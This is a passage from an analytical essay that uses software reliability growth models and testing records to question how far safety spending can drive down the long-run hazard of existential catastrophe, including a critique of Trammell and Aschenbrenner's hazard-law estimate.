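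Other evidence is closer to a rule of thumb. If the failure rate after a testing time t is k/t, the average wait for the next failure is t/k, which grows only in proportion to testing time. Brady and colleagues cite a common view among engineers that software needs at least 10,000 hours of testing to run for an average of 10,000 hours without failing. The ratio can be much worse. Miller's 1988 report relays Littlewood's observation that, in the data Musa and Okumoto used, the time between failures was at best about a hundredth of the total testing time, which corresponds to a k of about 100.

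A 1/t decline can't continue forever in a finite program. Each tenfold increase in testing removes about 2.3 × k faults, so a program with 1,000 faults and a k of 50 would run out of faults after roughly 500 million tests. *Infinite-failure models for a finite world* (Jones and Gregory, 1994) found in simulations that models with infinitely many failures are appropriate even when programmers repair faults perfectly or almost perfectly. The success of such a model is therefore not evidence that failures would continue forever.

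### Records that level off

Some failure rates stop falling. In *Reliability Growth Modeling and Testing*, the NASA engineer Harry Jones examined 14 test records, mostly from US military handbooks, with between 7 and 56 failures each. He used the cumulative failure rate, the number of failures so far divided by the elapsed time. In four records, this rate ended two to five times as high as it began. In nine of the other ten, he found a short burst of early failures followed by a roughly constant rate.

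In the longest record, the cumulative failure rate fell from 1.43 at the first failure to 0.147 at the seventh, but was still 0.135 at the fiftieth. Between the tenth and fiftieth failures, the system failed about 0.13 times per unit of time, so those 40 failures brought hardly any improvement.

To measure the early decline, Harry Jones subtracts the final cumulative rate and fits a power of time to the rest. The exponents for the nine records are between 0.93 and 1.18. They are not evidence that the hazard falls like 1/t, because the cumulative rate is the number of failures divided by the elapsed time. Once the early failures stop, their number is fixed, so their contribution to the cumulative rate falls like 1/t even though the current failure rate is constant.

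His method also makes a floor easy to find, because it treats the last value in each record as permanent, and a rate that was still falling slowly could look much the same. For the first five failures of the longest record, raising the assumed floor from zero to 0.22 raises the exponent from 0.55 to 1.23.

Ruling out a very low floor would take an extremely long record. Miller calculated in a 1988 report that 99% confidence in a failure rate below one in a billion per hour requires 4.6 billion hours (525,000 years) without a failure. By the same formula, 99% confidence that a constant catastrophe hazard is below 0.1% a year would require about 4,600 years without a catastrophe.

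Prior knowledge doesn't remove this difficulty. In another of Miller's examples, an engineer is 99% sure that a program is perfect, but gives a 1% chance that it fails once in a million runs. After 100,000 runs without a failure, that 1% drops only to 0.9%. Similarly, if someone hoped that the hazard floor was exactly zero, a safe record much shorter than the average wait for a catastrophe at the suspected floor would hardly change the odds.

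### One estimate of what safety spending buys

These records concern testing time, while the economic models need the effect of spending. Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley estimate that $400 billion of well-targeted spending over a decade would lower the decade's risk of existential catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points, from 1.85%. The starting risk comes from Toby Ord's educated guesses. Trammell and Aschenbrenner use only the proportional reduction, 5.4%, to estimate the exponent β in their hazard law. They value world consumption over the decade at about $626 trillion, so the spending leaves people with 99.936% of it. Solving

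0.99936^β = 0.946

gives a β of about 87. Since Shulman and Thornley's figure is a minimum, the true value would be higher if their estimate is right.

Their simulation used a β of only 2. With a constant β of 87, the simulated hazard would eventually fall by 0.98% a year instead of 0.4%, nearly as fast as with redundant safeguards. Under logarithmic utility, catastrophe would still be certain, but the hazard would be only about 0.012/t. The chance of survival would halve whenever the elapsed time grew by a factor of about 10^26.

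But a single estimate can't show whether β stays constant. An exponential law in which each trillion dollars of safety spending removes 13% of the remaining risk fits it equally well. So does a power law in spending itself, with risk proportional to 1/(1 + H/7), where H is safety spending in trillions of dollars. The table shows how much of the decade's risk would remain under each law.

| Safety spending over the decade | Exponential in spending | Power of remaining consumption, β = 87 | Power of spending |
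|---|---|---|---|
| $0.4 trillion (0.06% of consumption) | 94.6% | 94.6% | 94.6% |
| $4 trillion (0.6%) | 57% | 57% | 64% |
| $31 trillion (5%) | 1.3% | 1.2% | 18% |
| $63 trillion (10%) | 0.017% | 0.010% | 10% |

The three laws still roughly agree at ten times the spending in the estimate, but when spending reaches 10% of consumption, the risk under the power law in spending is at least 600 times as high as under either of the others. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's law stays close to the exponential one because (1 − h)^87 is nearly e^(−87h) when h, the share of consumption that people give up, is small.

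The estimate doesn't determine the exponent of the power law in spending either. An exponent of 2 fits if 14.2 replaces the 7 in the formula, and an exponent of 0.5 fits if 3.4 replaces it. If safety spending and consumption grow at the same steady rate, and each 1% rise in consumption raises the hazard by 1%, long-run survival is possible with an exponent of 2 but not 0.5.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that their calculation doesn't support a constant elasticity in general. They conclude only that safety must have diminishing returns over some range. The first 0.064% of consumption removes 5.4% of the risk, and further sacrifices can't keep removing risk at that pace because there isn't enough left to remove. They say this conclusion holds if the estimate is correct to within three orders of magnitude, but by their own figures the argument fails if the true reduction is more than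 about 85 times smaller.

### How civilizations differ from machines

Testing hours accumulate, so they resemble a stock of safety work more than a yearly budget. On that reading, Duane's slopes would correspond to a β of 0.3 to 0.6 in the growth conditions for power laws, and the k/t law to a β of 1. None of these values would be enough for long-run survival if risk-generating activity grew as fast as accumulated testing and raised the hazard in proportion. Money also may not buy testing hours at a fixed price. For example, if accumulated hours grew only with the square root of accumulated spending, the exponents for spending would be half those for hours.

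Engineers can also repair a machine after it fails. Suppose instead that each of the N faults in Littlewood's model is fatal to a civilization and nobody can detect it beforehand. Each civilization's hazard then stays constant. Among many such civilizations, those with the most dangerous faults would tend to die first, so the average hazard among the survivors would still fall, as

Na/(τ + t)

This hazard has an infinite total for every positive a, whereas repair made the total finite. The hazard among survivors can therefore fall simply because the most fragile are lost early. To survive in the long run, people have to find fatal faults through research, tests and near misses.

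Tests can miss faults that matter under other conditions. Brady and colleagues observe that a debugging team usually makes rapid progress and then finds few new faults, but another tester often finds important ones quickly. The first team has removed the faults its own tests could trigger. New technology can likewise expose a civilization to conditions its earlier safety work never covered.

New systems also bring new faults. If programmers introduce ν faults a year and each remains until it causes one failure, the failure rate settles at ν a year, however long testing continues. Brady and colleagues derive a similar floor for harmful mutations in a species, where failures to reproduce fall like 1/t towards a constant. They report that this agrees well with an experiment that followed *E. coli* bacteria for 10,000 generations. A civilization that keeps developing technology faces the same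 problem, as in Charles Jones's roulette model.
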